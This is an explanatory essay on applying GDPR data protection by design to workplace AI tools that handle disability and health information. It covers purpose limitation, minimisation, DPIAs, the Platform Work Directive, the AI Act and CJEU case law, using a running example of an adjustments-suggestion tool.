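# Privacy by design for AI systems that handle disability information at work under the GDPR

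## The GDPR rules and the machine-learning tools they govern

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the main EU law on how organisations may use information about people. It has applied since May 2018 and covers employers: a personnel file, a shortlist of applicants and a record of who opened which document can all fall under it. The GDPR applies to machine learning, the practice of fitting a statistical model to past examples so that it can make predictions about new ones, only where personal data are involved. Veale, Binns and Van Kleek (2018) point out in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* that training a model on personal data is itself a use of those data. The rules therefore cover building the model as well as whatever the employer later does with it.

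An employer with 2,000 staff might want a model to suggest workplace adjustments. If a worker writes that she struggles to follow meetings when several people talk at once, the model might suggest live captions, an agenda beforehand, or written instructions afterwards. Such a tool could help the employer comply with EU equality law, which requires it to make these changes for a disabled worker ("reasonable accommodation") unless the burden would be disproportionate. But the tool also collects accounts of what people find hard about their jobs. Some will name a diagnosis, and others will let an attentive reader guess one, as when a worker writes that mornings have been difficult since she started new medication.

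### The basic terms

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. The person need not be named. In an office with one wheelchair user, "the wheelchair user in accounts" identifies them. Under Recital 26 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before a law's articles), whether someone is identifiable depends on the means anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, the time and the available technology. If the employer replaces names with staff numbers and keeps the key in another system, the data are pseudonymised, but in the employer's hands they are still personal data. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, from which nobody could identify an individual by such means, but free text about people's difficulties is hard to anonymise.

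The controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. In the adjustments example, the employer is the controller. The software company that hosts the model is normally a processor, bound by contract to the employer's documented instructions. But if the company uses workers' descriptions to improve the product for its other customers, it oversteps that role by deciding on a purpose of its own, and Article 28(10) makes it a controller for that use.

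A controller needs a legal basis to use personal data. Article 6 lists six: the person's consent, a contract with them, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the controller or a third party, unless the person's own interests override them. Consent is often the weakest basis for an adjustments tool. Under Recital 42, consent is not freely given if the person cannot refuse without detriment, and few employees feel free to refuse their employer. The legal duty to accommodate is probably a stronger basis.

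Some data need more than a legal basis. Article 9 forbids the use of special-category data, which include data on health, ethnic origin, religious belief, trade union membership and sexual orientation, unless one of ten exceptions applies. An employer is most likely to rely on explicit consent, obligations under employment law, or occupational medicine, where a professional under a duty of secrecy handles the data. An employer's legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. Veale and colleagues add that special-category data include those a model deduces. A model that deduced depression from typing speed would therefore produce health data, even if nobody had been asked about their health.

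Under the GDPR's purpose limitation principle, an employer that collects descriptions of difficulties to arrange adjustments may not then use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. Choosing whom to make redundant is clearly incompatible. Training a new model on three years of old requests is harder to judge, and the situation is common because an organisation's existing records are its cheapest training data.

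Data minimisation means that the data must be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. The adjustments model needs a description of the difficulty and some information about the job. It seldom needs the diagnosis, the date of onset or the name of a doctor. But a form that collects too little information to produce useful suggestions probably does not meet the adequacy requirement.

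Under the storage limitation principle, the controller may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, and Recital 39 calls for a deadline for erasure or a periodic review. Once the worker has her captions, most of what she wrote is no longer needed for that purpose. Deleting her text from a database is fairly simple, but it is harder to know whether any of it remains in a model trained on it in the meantime.

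### Disability as health data

Article 4(15) of the GDPR defines data concerning health as personal data related to a person's physical or mental health that reveal something about their health status. The definition does not mention disability, but Recital 35 lists it as health data whatever the source of the information, so a line manager's email about a disability counts as much as a doctor's letter. A recital only guides how the articles are interpreted, but this one is clear enough that an employer should assume a record of someone's disability is health data.

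Many disabled people would not describe their disability as a health matter. A medical description places the problem in a person's body or mind. Disability activists have long argued for the social model, which places much of it in the person's surroundings, such as stairs or meetings without captions. Some Deaf people who sign regard themselves as members of a linguistic minority, not as patients. Other disabled people find that a medical description fits them well enough, particularly if they live with pain or fatigue that no change to a building would remove. The wording is also contested. Binns and Kirkham (2021), in *How Could Equality and Data Protection Law Shape AI Fairness*, a study of UK law, write "people with disabilities", as the UN's disability convention does, and acknowledge that others prefer to put the identity first.

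The disagreement matters to designers because classifying information as health data brings stronger protection but can also tempt an employer to ask medical questions. It is often enough to record a functional need, which is what a person needs in order to do a task, without a diagnosis. A manager can act on "needs written instructions" but would have to guess what to do about "has ADHD". Recording only the need reduces what the employer learns, but a need listed next to a name may still reveal something about health, so the record may still fall under Article 9.

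The employer also cannot solve the problem by remaining unaware of workers' disabilities. Binns and Kirkham argue that disability needs a different approach to fairness in AI from other protected characteristics, in large part because of the duty to accommodate. They suggest that data protection law may restrict the use of disability status in an automated decision even when equality law, in practice, requires the decision to take it into account.

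### Privacy by design and Article 25

The idea that engineers should build privacy into technology predates the term "privacy by design". The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, traces the idea to the 1970s. The EDPS's *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018) credits David Chaum and others with the early technical research, on subjects such as anonymous communication and privacy in statistical records.

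The term "privacy by design" came from Ann Cavoukian, Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner. In *The 7 Foundational Principles*, she asked organisations to prevent privacy harms before they happen, make privacy the default setting, embed it in the design, keep full functionality, secure data from collection to destruction, stay open to outside checking, and put the individual's interests first. With privacy as the default, she wrote, "If an individual does nothing, their privacy still remains intact." The principle about functionality is more debatable. Cavoukian held that privacy need not come at the expense of other aims and that the supposed trade-offs are often unnecessary. That is often true; for example, an adjustments tool that never asks for a diagnosis may work just as well as one that does. But a model that receives less and less information must at some point get worse.

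Privacy by design was a set of non-binding principles when the world's privacy commissioners recognised it in a resolution in October 2010. The EU's regulators pressed for its inclusion in the coming law, and it became Article 25 of the GDPR, under the heading "data protection by design and by default". A controller must put suitable technical and organisational measures in place both when it decides how to process personal data and during the processing itself. By default, it may process only the data necessary for each specific purpose, which limits how much it collects, what it does with the data, how long it keeps them and who can access them. The European Data Protection Supervisor uses "privacy by design" for the broader idea, including its ethical aims, and "data protection by design" for the legal duty. *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020)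 gives the joint interpretation of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national authorities sit.

A company that breaches Article 25 can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a breach of the basic principles, or of Articles 6 or 9, the maximum rises to €20 million or 4%, again whichever is higher. A badly designed tool could easily breach both sets of rules. For example, a form with a required field for a diagnosis the employer does not need breaches both Article 25 and the basic principle of data minimisation.

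Article 25 binds controllers but not the companies that develop the products, although the regulators had asked for a principle that bound designers and producers too. Recital 78 only encourages producers to take data protection into account. The EDPS calls this a serious limitation. It matters particularly for workplace software, because an employer with 2,000 staff will probably buy its adjustments tool but is still responsible for the design. The employer can put commercial pressure on vendors, since the GDPR allows it to hire only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and a vendor that cannot offer them should lose the sale.

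### Where personal data sit in a machine-learning system

Designing for privacy requires knowing where the data are, and a machine-learning system contains data in more places than the on-screen form. Training fits a model to past data, and inference applies the finished model to new input. The table covers both stages for the adjustments tool.

| Stage | What happens | Personal data at this stage |
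|---|---|---|
| Collection | A worker types a description of a difficulty | The text, her login, the time, perhaps her job and department |
| Preprocessing | Software removes names and sorts the text by topic | The original, the cleaned copy and often a key linking the two |
| Training | The vendor fits a model to past requests and the adjustments that followed | Every request in the training set |
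| Stored model | The vendor saves the model's parameters, the numbers it learned | Possibly traces of the training requests |
| Inference | The model receives a new request and returns suggestions | The new text and the suggestions, which may themselves hint at a condition |
| Logs | The system records inputs, outputs and errors | Further copies of the text, often with login and time |

*SoK* (Staab, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025), a survey of data minimisation in machine learning, describes a similar flow in a hospital. Patients supply data, the hospital collects it, and a cloud company trains and runs the model. At work, the worker, the employer and the vendor fill the same three roles. The survey identifies six points where an intruder, or a party the patient does not trust, could obtain information: the training data before and after preprocessing, the inference data before and after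 preprocessing, the stored data, and the model itself.

Where a safeguard belongs in this flow depends on whom the worker has reason to fear. If she fears a hacker at the vendor, the employer can remove names before sending anything on. This doesn't protect her from her own manager, because the employer has already seen the text. Staab and colleagues argue that a measure that protects people from an untrustworthy collector will in many cases also protect them at later stages, whereas a measure that protects only the finished model assumes that everyone who handles the data earlier can be trusted. With disability information at work, the worker often has reason to fear the collector.

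The stored model is the least intuitive entry in the table because it looks like a long list of numbers, but researchers have found ways to recover information about the training data from it. A membership inference attack reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training set. Model inversion recovers typical training inputs, and data extraction recovers complete ones. Membership alone can be harmful to reveal. If the training set holds only people who asked for disability adjustments, learning that a colleague is in it reveals roughly what she wanted to keep private. The EDPB (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous and that authorities should assess claims of anonymity case by case, so a vendor's assertion that no personal data remains in the model is not enough.

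Logs get less attention because they are not part of the model itself. Engineers keep them to trace faults and investigate security incidents. An employer could delete every request from the main database on schedule and still have the full text in an error log, which is subject to the same storage limit. Logs matter even more where the employer trains nothing and sends workers' requests to a ready-made language model. Someone else is then responsible for the training rows of the table, but the employer is still responsible for collection, inference and logging.

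### Four kinds of tool

Hiring and screening tools rank CVs, score online tests or sift recorded interviews. They rarely include questions about health, but a two-year gap in a CV, a slow result on a timed task or a request for extra time may each suggest a disability. Applicants often do not know which of these affected the result.

Tools for monitoring absence and performance track current workers over months or years, using data such as sick days, calls per hour, typing patterns and missed targets. This data is health-adjacent, meaning that someone may be able to deduce health or disability from it even though it was not collected as medical information. These tools closely fit the definition of profiling in Article 4(4) of the GDPR, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person. Its examples include performance at work, health, reliability and behaviour, and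 a model meant to predict one of these may well predict another too.

Assistive and accommodation tools include live captioning, dictation, image description for blind users and the adjustments model from the running example. Information about disability is closely related to the purpose of these tools, so the employer has a better case for using some of it. But if managers can later see who asked for what, and how often, the adjustments tool has become a monitoring tool, regardless of how the contract describes it.

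General assistants with memory are chatbots that staff use for many tasks and that carry facts over from one conversation to another. A worker who asks for help wording an email about a deadline she missed during a flare-up of Crohn's disease has put a diagnosis into a system that her employer bought for drafting emails. The assistant may draw on that diagnosis weeks later in an unrelated task. Purpose limitation is hard to apply because the purpose depends largely on what the user types next. The EDPB's *AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (2025), a report on language models prepared for the Board, is one starting point for designers, although the Board does not vouch for its accuracy. The most important choices include whether memory is on when the worker first logs in and whether an administrator can read it. Both are default settings, so Article 25 applies to them.

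## What the legal texts ask of a designer and an employer

The employer with 2,000 staff has to write down what its adjustments tool is for before building or buying it. Most of the other legal questions depend on this purpose, including what the form may ask, how long the employer may keep the answers and whether anyone may reuse them.

### How specific a purpose must be

Finck and Biega (2021), in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems*, divide Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR into two duties. The controller must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes", and it must not use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. It must settle the purpose no later than when it collects the data.

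A purpose is specific enough if a reader can tell which uses it includes and which it leaves out. European data protection authorities have long regarded "future research" and "improving users' experience" as too vague without more detail. "Supporting staff wellbeing" would surely fail too, since it could cover captions, a meditation app and a list of people likely to burn out. "Suggesting and arranging workplace adjustments for the worker who asks for them" would probably pass. A longer notice is not necessarily clearer, because one full of disclaimers can leave a worker less sure what will happen to her request.

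A purpose is explicit if the workers, the vendor and the data protection authority would all understand it in the same way. It is legitimate only if it complies with employment and equality law as well as data protection law, so screening out disabled applicants is not legitimate, however precisely the employer describes it. If the employer states no purpose, or a misleading one, the authority can still work out the real purpose from the facts and from what workers could reasonably expect.

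### Reusing accommodation requests to predict absence

Suppose that after three years the employer holds 600 accommodation requests and wants to train a model on them, together with sick-leave records, to predict which workers will be absent next quarter. This is a new purpose. The GDPR allows some changes of purpose, but Funta and Kohlenz (2026) describe the conditions as narrow and the compatibility test in Article 6(4) as the most important of them.

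A controller can avoid the compatibility test in Article 6(4) if it has the person's consent, or if an EU or national law allows the new use as a necessary and proportionate way to protect an important public interest. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 2 March 2023, C-268/21, Norra Stockholm Bygg* describes a case about the second exception. A Swedish builder had kept an electronic staff register for tax inspections, and its opponent in a civil dispute asked the court to order the builder to produce it. The EU Court of Justice treated producing the register as a change of purpose that had to be assessed for necessity and proportionality. No comparable law supports using accommodation requests to predict absence, so the employer has to weigh the five factors in Article 6(4).

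The link between providing adjustments and forecasting absence is weak, although the employer could say that both help it keep people at work. The worker asked for captions so that she could follow meetings, whereas the forecast helps a manager plan for her absences or perhaps replace her.

The leading case on this factor is *Digi*, which the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) decided in 2022. Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had copied customer data into a test database after a server fault. The Court looked for a specific, logical and sufficiently close link between the old purpose and the new one. Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* explains that Digi had collected the data to conclude and perform subscription contracts, and that correcting errors was linked to that purpose. Copying a few accommodation requests to fix a fault in the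 adjustments tool would be comparable, but using them to predict absence would not.

The context of collection includes the worker's relationship with her employer and what she could reasonably expect to happen to her data. She depends on the employer for her income, and she had to describe her difficulty to get something the law entitles her to, so she would expect confidentiality. If people had little choice about handing over their data, an authority should assess the new use more strictly.

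The range of compatible uses under Article 6(4) depends partly on the nature of the data, and it narrows as the data becomes more sensitive. The article specifically mentions special-category data, which includes the health data in many of the requests.

A high predicted absence could cost a worker a promotion or a contract renewal. Something similar has already happened on delivery platforms. In 2020, a court in Bologna ruled against Deliveroo because its system reduced riders' access to shifts after they had missed work, even through illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). The predictions would also affect people who are not in the data, because colleagues who heard about them would probably stop asking for adjustments.

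Safeguards such as encryption and pseudonymisation count in the employer's favour, but they do little here. The forecast is useful to a manager only if it points to a particular worker, so somebody has to reconnect the score with her name. With a forecast for a department of 200 people, the employer could instead aggregate the records first and make sure that nobody could use the result for a decision about an individual.

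The individual forecast fails on nearly every factor. Bird & Bird describe the factors as examples and suggest that satisfying even one may be enough. That seems too generous for health data, since an employer could then encrypt its files and reuse them for almost anything. The departmental forecast is much more likely to pass, but it would have to be worth doing, and old accommodation requests may add very little to what the sick-leave totals already show.

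Data reused for a compatible purpose is still subject to a time limit. Mondaq's *CJEU clarifies the interpretation of purpose and storage limitation principles* reports that the court in *Digi* also held that a controller may not keep data in a test database for longer than the tests require. Digi had kept its copy for about 18 months, until a hacker got into it and alerted the company.

### Whether a reusable model can have a purpose

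The absence model at least has a purpose that can be tested. A general language model can be used to summarise a contract, draft an email or guess from a worker's messages that she is ill, and the company that trained it did not have to choose between those uses. Critics infer that such a model has no purpose that anyone could specify. "To train an AI model" describes a means, as "to build a database" would. Without a purpose, no one can judge whether the data were necessary or whether a later use is compatible with the reason they were collected.

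In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier warn that a developer can anonymise a dataset, train a model on it and then claim that the GDPR no longer applies to either. This leaves both open to reuse in screening job applicants or scoring insurance risks. They think a model's purpose can be specified, but object that current law doesn't attach one to the model itself. They propose that the law make developers state a model's purpose and confine its use to that purpose.

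Finck and Biega start from the same tension between the principle and systems that use large amounts of data, but argue that controllers can apply the principle meaningfully. They also note that the law already allows some flexibility, because a controller may use data for a new purpose that is close enough to the original one, or rely on a further legal ground such as consent or scientific research.

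The usual reply to the critics is to set separate purposes for development and deployment. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, takes this approach in its guidance on developing AI. Under the guidance, a developer that cannot yet know the eventual uses should state the type of model and the capabilities it can foresee. Developing "a generative AI model" is too vague a purpose, but developing a language model that can answer questions, translate and summarise is specific enough. Whoever deploys the model then needs a separate purpose for that use.

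Describing a model's purpose by listing its capabilities works well for the adjustments tool. The vendor trains a model to match difficulties at work with adjustments, and the employer uses it to make suggestions to a worker who asks. The approach is less convincing for general models. The list can be so long that it excludes hardly anything, and people whose data went into training learn little from it about where the model will be used. An employer that deploys a general assistant can still specify how it will use the assistant, and is responsible for doing so.

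Some researchers would rather enforce the limit in the data itself. *Catch-Only-One* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that certain changes to a model's input barely affect its output. The method alters the data in ways that barely affect the authorised model but make other models fail. The paper's mathematical bounds show that the damage to an unauthorised model's performance grows with the mismatch between the two models. The experiments used image models and models that combine images with text, a setting quite different from written accommodation requests. The method also controls only which model can use the data, so an authorised model can still be used for a forbidden purpose. It would not restrain an employer that keeps the original files.

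### Minimisation as a test of necessity

Once the employer has a specific purpose, it can check whether a less intrusive means than each piece of data would serve that purpose as well. Recital 39 of the GDPR contains the strictest form of this test, under which a controller should use personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. An employer that wants to know whether its offices need more quiet rooms should first ask whether it needs personal data at all, since counting bookings might be enough. If it does, it should then ask whether fewer data, less detailed data or aggregated data would do.

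The EDPB's Guidelines 4/2019 give the example of a courier company that wants to improve its delivery times and fuel use, and whose records could reveal how each driver behaves. The company can pseudonymise the drivers, change the keys often and replace addresses with larger areas. It can then still check whether its routes are efficient without monitoring the drivers.

The adjustments tool usually doesn't need a diagnosis, but a worker with epilepsy, for example, may need colleagues to know what to do during a seizure. A vague description of her functional need might be dangerous. An optional field would let her explain her condition without making everyone else disclose one.

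The necessity test can also be applied to model building. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue for AI applications, requires developers to document why they could not have built the model with less sensitive data. The vendor should carry this burden because it can compare the model with one built on less sensitive data, while the worker cannot see the training set.

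The GDPR sets no threshold for how closely a less intrusive model must match a more intrusive one to serve the purpose "as well". If a model that uses diagnoses chooses a suitable adjustment 86% of the time and one without them does so 85% of the time, a sensible employer would ask what the extra percentage point does for workers in practice, and whether a short conversation would correct the same errors.

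### Article 25 step by step

Article 25 requires a controller to build minimisation, among other principles, into its systems, but does not list approved technologies. The EDPB's Guidelines 4/2019 emphasise effectiveness. A measure must achieve what the controller intended for the processing in question, and the controller must be able to demonstrate that it does. The controller may choose its own indicators, such as the number of complaints or the time taken to answer people who exercise their rights, so it can choose ones that make the system look better than it is. A lack of complaints about the adjustments tool may mean that it protects people well or that they do not know what it stores. The share of stored requests that contain an unnecessary diagnosis would be more informative.

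The employer must take account of the **state of the art**, which means knowing what protective technology the market offers and keeping up with it. The EDPB places this standard somewhere between generally accepted practice and the latest research. A technique that exists only in a research paper, like the one by Wang and colleagues, is therefore not yet compulsory. If several vendors sell software that strips names and diagnoses out of free text, an employer would need a good reason to do without it. The standard changes over time, so a measure that was adequate when the employer signed the contract may later fall short. It also covers organisational measures, since good redaction software is of little use if managers forward the original emails to one another.

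An employer can take account of the money, time and staff a measure requires, and can choose the cheaper of two equally effective measures. But the EDPB does not accept cost as a reason to leave the data protection principles unimplemented, so an employer that cannot afford to run the tool lawfully should not run it.

The employer has to identify the risks to workers and assess how likely and serious each one is. Standards and checklists can help, but the employer must still assess the particular system. The EDPB lists special-category data and unequal power among the factors to consider, and an adjustments tool involves both. A more likely harm than hacking is that a manager reads a worker's request and quietly passes them over for a project. Encryption would not prevent this, and a generic security checklist would probably focus on hackers.

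The EDPB counts procurement as part of the planning stage, and changes get more expensive once a contract is in place. While the system runs, the employer must regularly review its own measures and the vendor's operations. Systems that predate the GDPR are not exempt, so a personnel database from 2012 needs the same scrutiny as a new chatbot.

The rule on defaults in Article 25(2) requires an employer that buys a ready-made product to switch off any function that lacks a legal basis or does not fit the employer's purposes.

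The Guidelines apply this to a company considering customer relationship management software. The company asks the vendor to list every function and match it to a purpose, and does not use any that fail the assessment. An employer could do the same with personnel software. If the adjustments module includes a dashboard that ranks teams by number of requests, the employer should find this out before signing and keep the dashboard turned off.

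### When a DPIA is required

Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. A DPIA is always required for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions, for large-scale use of special-category data, and for large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area. Each national authority also publishes a list of processing that needs a DPIA.

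For less obvious cases, the EU's data protection authorities agreed on nine warning signs in 2017, and they consider two usually enough to require a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). An adjustments tool has at least two, since it handles sensitive data and the authorities regard employees as vulnerable because of the imbalance of power with their employer. A machine-learning model may add a third, the innovative use of technology. So the employer should carry out a DPIA even if it could argue that 2,000 workers are not "large-scale", a term the GDPR leaves undefined. A model that predicts individual absence almost certainly requires one.

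Under Recital 43 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, platforms that assign work through an app should always carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for their automated monitoring and decision-making systems.

A data protection impact assessment must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary and proportionate, analyse the risks and set out the measures against them. Where appropriate, the employer must seek the views of the people affected or their representatives. This could well be the most useful step, since disabled workers are more likely than a software vendor to know what a manager might do with a list of requests. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the employer must consult the data protection authority before starting the processing.

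### The routes to disability data at work

An employer needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9 to use health data, even if the tool collects little and has careful defaults. The Court of Justice confirmed in 2023 that controllers must satisfy both articles when they process health data.

An employer that handles disability information must satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9. If a worker writes about her multiple sclerosis on a public profile, Article 9(2)(e) lifts the ban on processing that information because she has manifestly made it public, but her employer still has no legal basis under Article 6 for copying the post into her personnel file. For an absence forecast, the employer's interest in planning staff levels might satisfy Article 6 but cannot satisfy Article 9.

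| Use | Possible basis in Article 6 | Possible exception in Article 9 | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging the captions a worker asked for | Legal obligation | Employment law, 9(2)(b) | Lawful, if limited to what is needed |
| An occupational physician assessing fitness for night work | Legal obligation | Occupational medicine, 9(2)(h) | Lawful, if the physician keeps the medical details |
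| Predicting each worker's absence from old requests | Legitimate interests, at best | None that fits | Unlawful |
| A vendor improving its product with workers' health data | Legitimate interests, at best | None that fits, short of valid explicit consent | Probably unlawful |

The explicit consent exception can be hard to rely on at work, because a worker who needs her manager's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. She can also withdraw her consent at any time, and the employer would then lose its permission to hold a record that it may need to keep providing her adjustment.

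The EU legislature set a stricter rule on consent for platform work. Under Recital 39 of the Platform Work Directive, a platform worker's consent cannot be assumed to be freely given, so platforms should not rely on it. The GDPR does not generally rule out consent in ordinary employment. Consent can work there if workers can refuse without any disadvantage, for example if a worker can choose, on equal terms, between a dictation program that stores a profile of her voice and a version that does not.

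Article 9(2)(b) of the GDPR is the natural exception for accommodation. It allows a controller to use health data where necessary to carry out obligations, or exercise rights, under employment and social security law. The obligation to accommodate comes from Article 5 of Directive 2000/78, the EU's main law on equal treatment at work. It requires employers to take appropriate measures, "where needed in a particular case", so that a disabled person can get a job, do it and advance in it, unless the burden would be disproportionate. The measures can include changes to equipment, working hours or the distribution of tasks. Whether the burden is disproportionate depends on factors such as the cost, the employer's size and any public funding available.

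A directive is addressed to the member states, so a private employer's obligation comes from the national law that implements it. Article 9(2)(b) likewise applies only as far as EU law, national law or a collective agreement authorises the use and provides safeguards. A designer therefore has to know which country the tool will run in.

The words "in a particular case" also limit what the employer can collect. They support asking a worker who wants an adjustment what she finds difficult, and perhaps asking for confirmation if her entitlement is unclear. A speculative health questionnaire for all 2,000 staff goes beyond those words, and training a model on everyone's old requests is hard to fit within them. The employer might argue that a better model would help it accommodate future colleagues, but it can meet its duty to each of them by talking to them, so the training is hard to describe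 as necessary.

Article 9(2)(h) permits processing for occupational medicine and for assessing an employee's working capacity, on the basis of law or a contract with a health professional. Under Article 9(3), a professional bound by secrecy, or someone else under a comparable duty, must process the data or take responsibility for the processing. An ordinary personnel department does not qualify. The software therefore needs separate storage that the employer's administrators cannot open. The physician can see the diagnosis and test results, while the manager receives a conclusion such as "no night shifts until June".

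Article 9(4) lets member states add conditions for processing health data, and Article 88 lets them adopt more specific rules for employment, by law or by collective agreement. The employment rules must include measures to protect workers' dignity and fundamental rights, particularly where the employer uses monitoring systems.

Germany has used this freedom in section 26 of its Federal Data Protection Act. An employer may process health data if this is necessary to exercise rights or meet obligations under labour and social law, and if it has no reason to think that the worker's interest in preventing the processing prevails. The second condition adds a balancing test that is not in Article 9(2)(b). When German courts assess whether consent is free, they must consider the worker's dependence on the employer. Consent may be free if the worker gains a legal or economic advantage, or if both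 sides want the same thing. Consent given with a request for captions could therefore qualify, unlike consent to a wellness app that reports to management. A 2023 Court of Justice ruling on a similarly worded state law cast doubt on part of section 26, mainly the general rule on employee data in its first paragraph.

Other German laws affect the design. If a worker has been ill for more than six weeks within a year, the employer must offer her a procedure to help her stay in work. The employer must first tell her what the procedure is for and which data will be collected and used. She can decline. A works council, where there is one, has a right of co-determination over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. A vendor selling to German employers can expect the works council to ask who can see the request log.

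### Laws that limit purposes directly

The GDPR leaves most of these judgements to the controller, though an authority or a court can overrule them. Three newer EU laws remove some of this discretion by banning particular uses.

Article 7(1) of the Platform Work Directive contains the broadest ban relating to disability. Digital labour platforms may not use automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process personal data in order to infer a person's disability or state of health, "including chronic disease or HIV status". They also may not process any data about emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or collect data while the person is neither working nor offering to work. There is no exception for consent or legitimate interests.

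Equinet's *Platform Work Directive*, a summary by the network of European equality bodies, notes that most of the Directive's rules on algorithmic management apply whatever a person's contractual status. This is essential because most people in platform work are formally self-employed. But the Directive covers only businesses that organise work through a website or app using automated systems, so it would not apply to an ordinary employer with 2,000 office staff.

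The ban on processing data *to infer* disability seems to apply only when the platform is trying to find out. A system that gives fewer jobs to slow riders may disadvantage disabled people without inferring anything about their health. Equality law may help those riders, but Article 7 probably won't. The ban on data about psychological state covers any such data, including what a rider volunteers. Read literally, it would stop an automated system from acting on a rider's message that panic attacks prevent her from working in heavy traffic. The platform would have to send such messages to a person, which may be the better design anyway.

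Only four member states wrote the Directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, Stawiska (2026) reported for EUobserver in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Haász (2026) names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, an account of that report on the Hungarian news site 444. About ten others had finished consultations or published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the Directive.

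Germany was further behind. On 1 December, Simet and Bacciarelli listed it with Denmark among eight countries that had not published a draft. A month earlier, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) had reported in *Employees without Employers* that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, was calling on the government to present one. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

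The delay matters to a rider in Berlin because an individual generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has transposed it. If a platform infers that she has a chronic illness, she can still rely on the GDPR, but the platform can try to argue that an exception applies. In a country that has transposed Article 7 correctly, the platform would have no exception to argue for. The Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which, as Simet and Bacciarelli note, fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in transposing the directive that protects whistle-blowers.

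The EU's AI Act (2024) has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies to all employers and to the companies that sell such systems. The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, such as faces, voices or movements, and the European Commission reads the workplace ban in the same way. The ban therefore covers a system that infers stress from the rhythm of someone's typing, but not one that infers it from the words typed. The Act also does not count pain and fatigue as emotions. Exhaustion may reveal more about a disability than a frown does, but an employer that used a camera to detect it would have to look to the GDPR for limits.

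The European Health Data Space Regulation (2025) lets researchers, companies and public bodies apply to reuse health records from across the EU. Most of its rules on reuse apply from March 2029. Article 54 forbids using data obtained this way for decisions about job offers, or for other decisions that harm people on the basis of their health data. The Regulation does not govern what an employer learns from its own staff.

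The European Health Data Space Regulation allows algorithms to be trained for health research, which again raises the problem that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe. A company could lawfully train a model on hospital records to detect early Parkinson's disease from speech. If a recruiter later ran recorded interviews through that model, the recruiter would not be using the hospital records. The GDPR would still cover the interview data, and the deduction about the applicant would be health data. But it is unclear whether Article 54 would apply to the recruiter's use of the model.

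## Court rulings on health data, staff data and pseudonymised data

The GDPR has no rule on how easily someone must be able to deduce an illness from ordinary data before those data count as health data. The Court of Justice has worked out an answer case by case, mostly in disputes unrelated to employment. A national court asks it what EU law means, then applies the answer to the dispute. Other courts in the EU follow the same interpretation, so an employer designing a personnel system must take account of a ruling about pharmacy customers and judge how far it applies to staff.

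### When ordinary data become health data

*OT* (2022) was about sexual orientation. Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner, and published most of each declaration online. A partner's name often shows whether somebody is gay. Article 9 did not clearly cover such names, because it refers to data "revealing" ethnic origin but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" suggests a more direct link. The CJEU rejected this distinction, partly because the GDPR's definition of health data uses the word "reveal". Article 9 therefore fully protects data that indirectly disclose a sensitive fact, whether about health or sexual orientation.

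The Court also thought Lithuania could have tackled conflicts of interest by publishing the word "partner" and the partner's business interests, without a name. An employer can often leave out names too. For example, a finance team that pays for a hearing loop needs an amount and a cost centre, but not the name of the worker who will use it.

A year later the Court ruled on Facebook, in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt*. Germany's competition authority had objected to the way Meta collected data about its users' visits to other websites and apps and linked them to their Facebook accounts. The CJEU held that Article 9 applies if this processing can reveal sensitive information, even where the user typed nothing into the site, and regardless of whether the information is correct or Meta is trying to obtain it. The Court also held that users do not make a fact public merely by visiting a website about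 it. The closest parallel at work is a network log showing that a worker spent her lunch break reading about life with multiple sclerosis. The log reveals this even if the employer keeps it purely for security.

The same judgment contains a rule on mixed datasets that is important for chatbots and free-text forms. If a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the ban covers the whole set if even one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies. If a general assistant stores 5,000 messages about spreadsheets and one about Crohn's disease, the ban could therefore cover all of them. The safest design separates the data early, for example through a dedicated channel for adjustments or a filter that runs on the worker's own device before the system stores anything. If the employer waits a month to run a clean-up script, that is probably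 too late.

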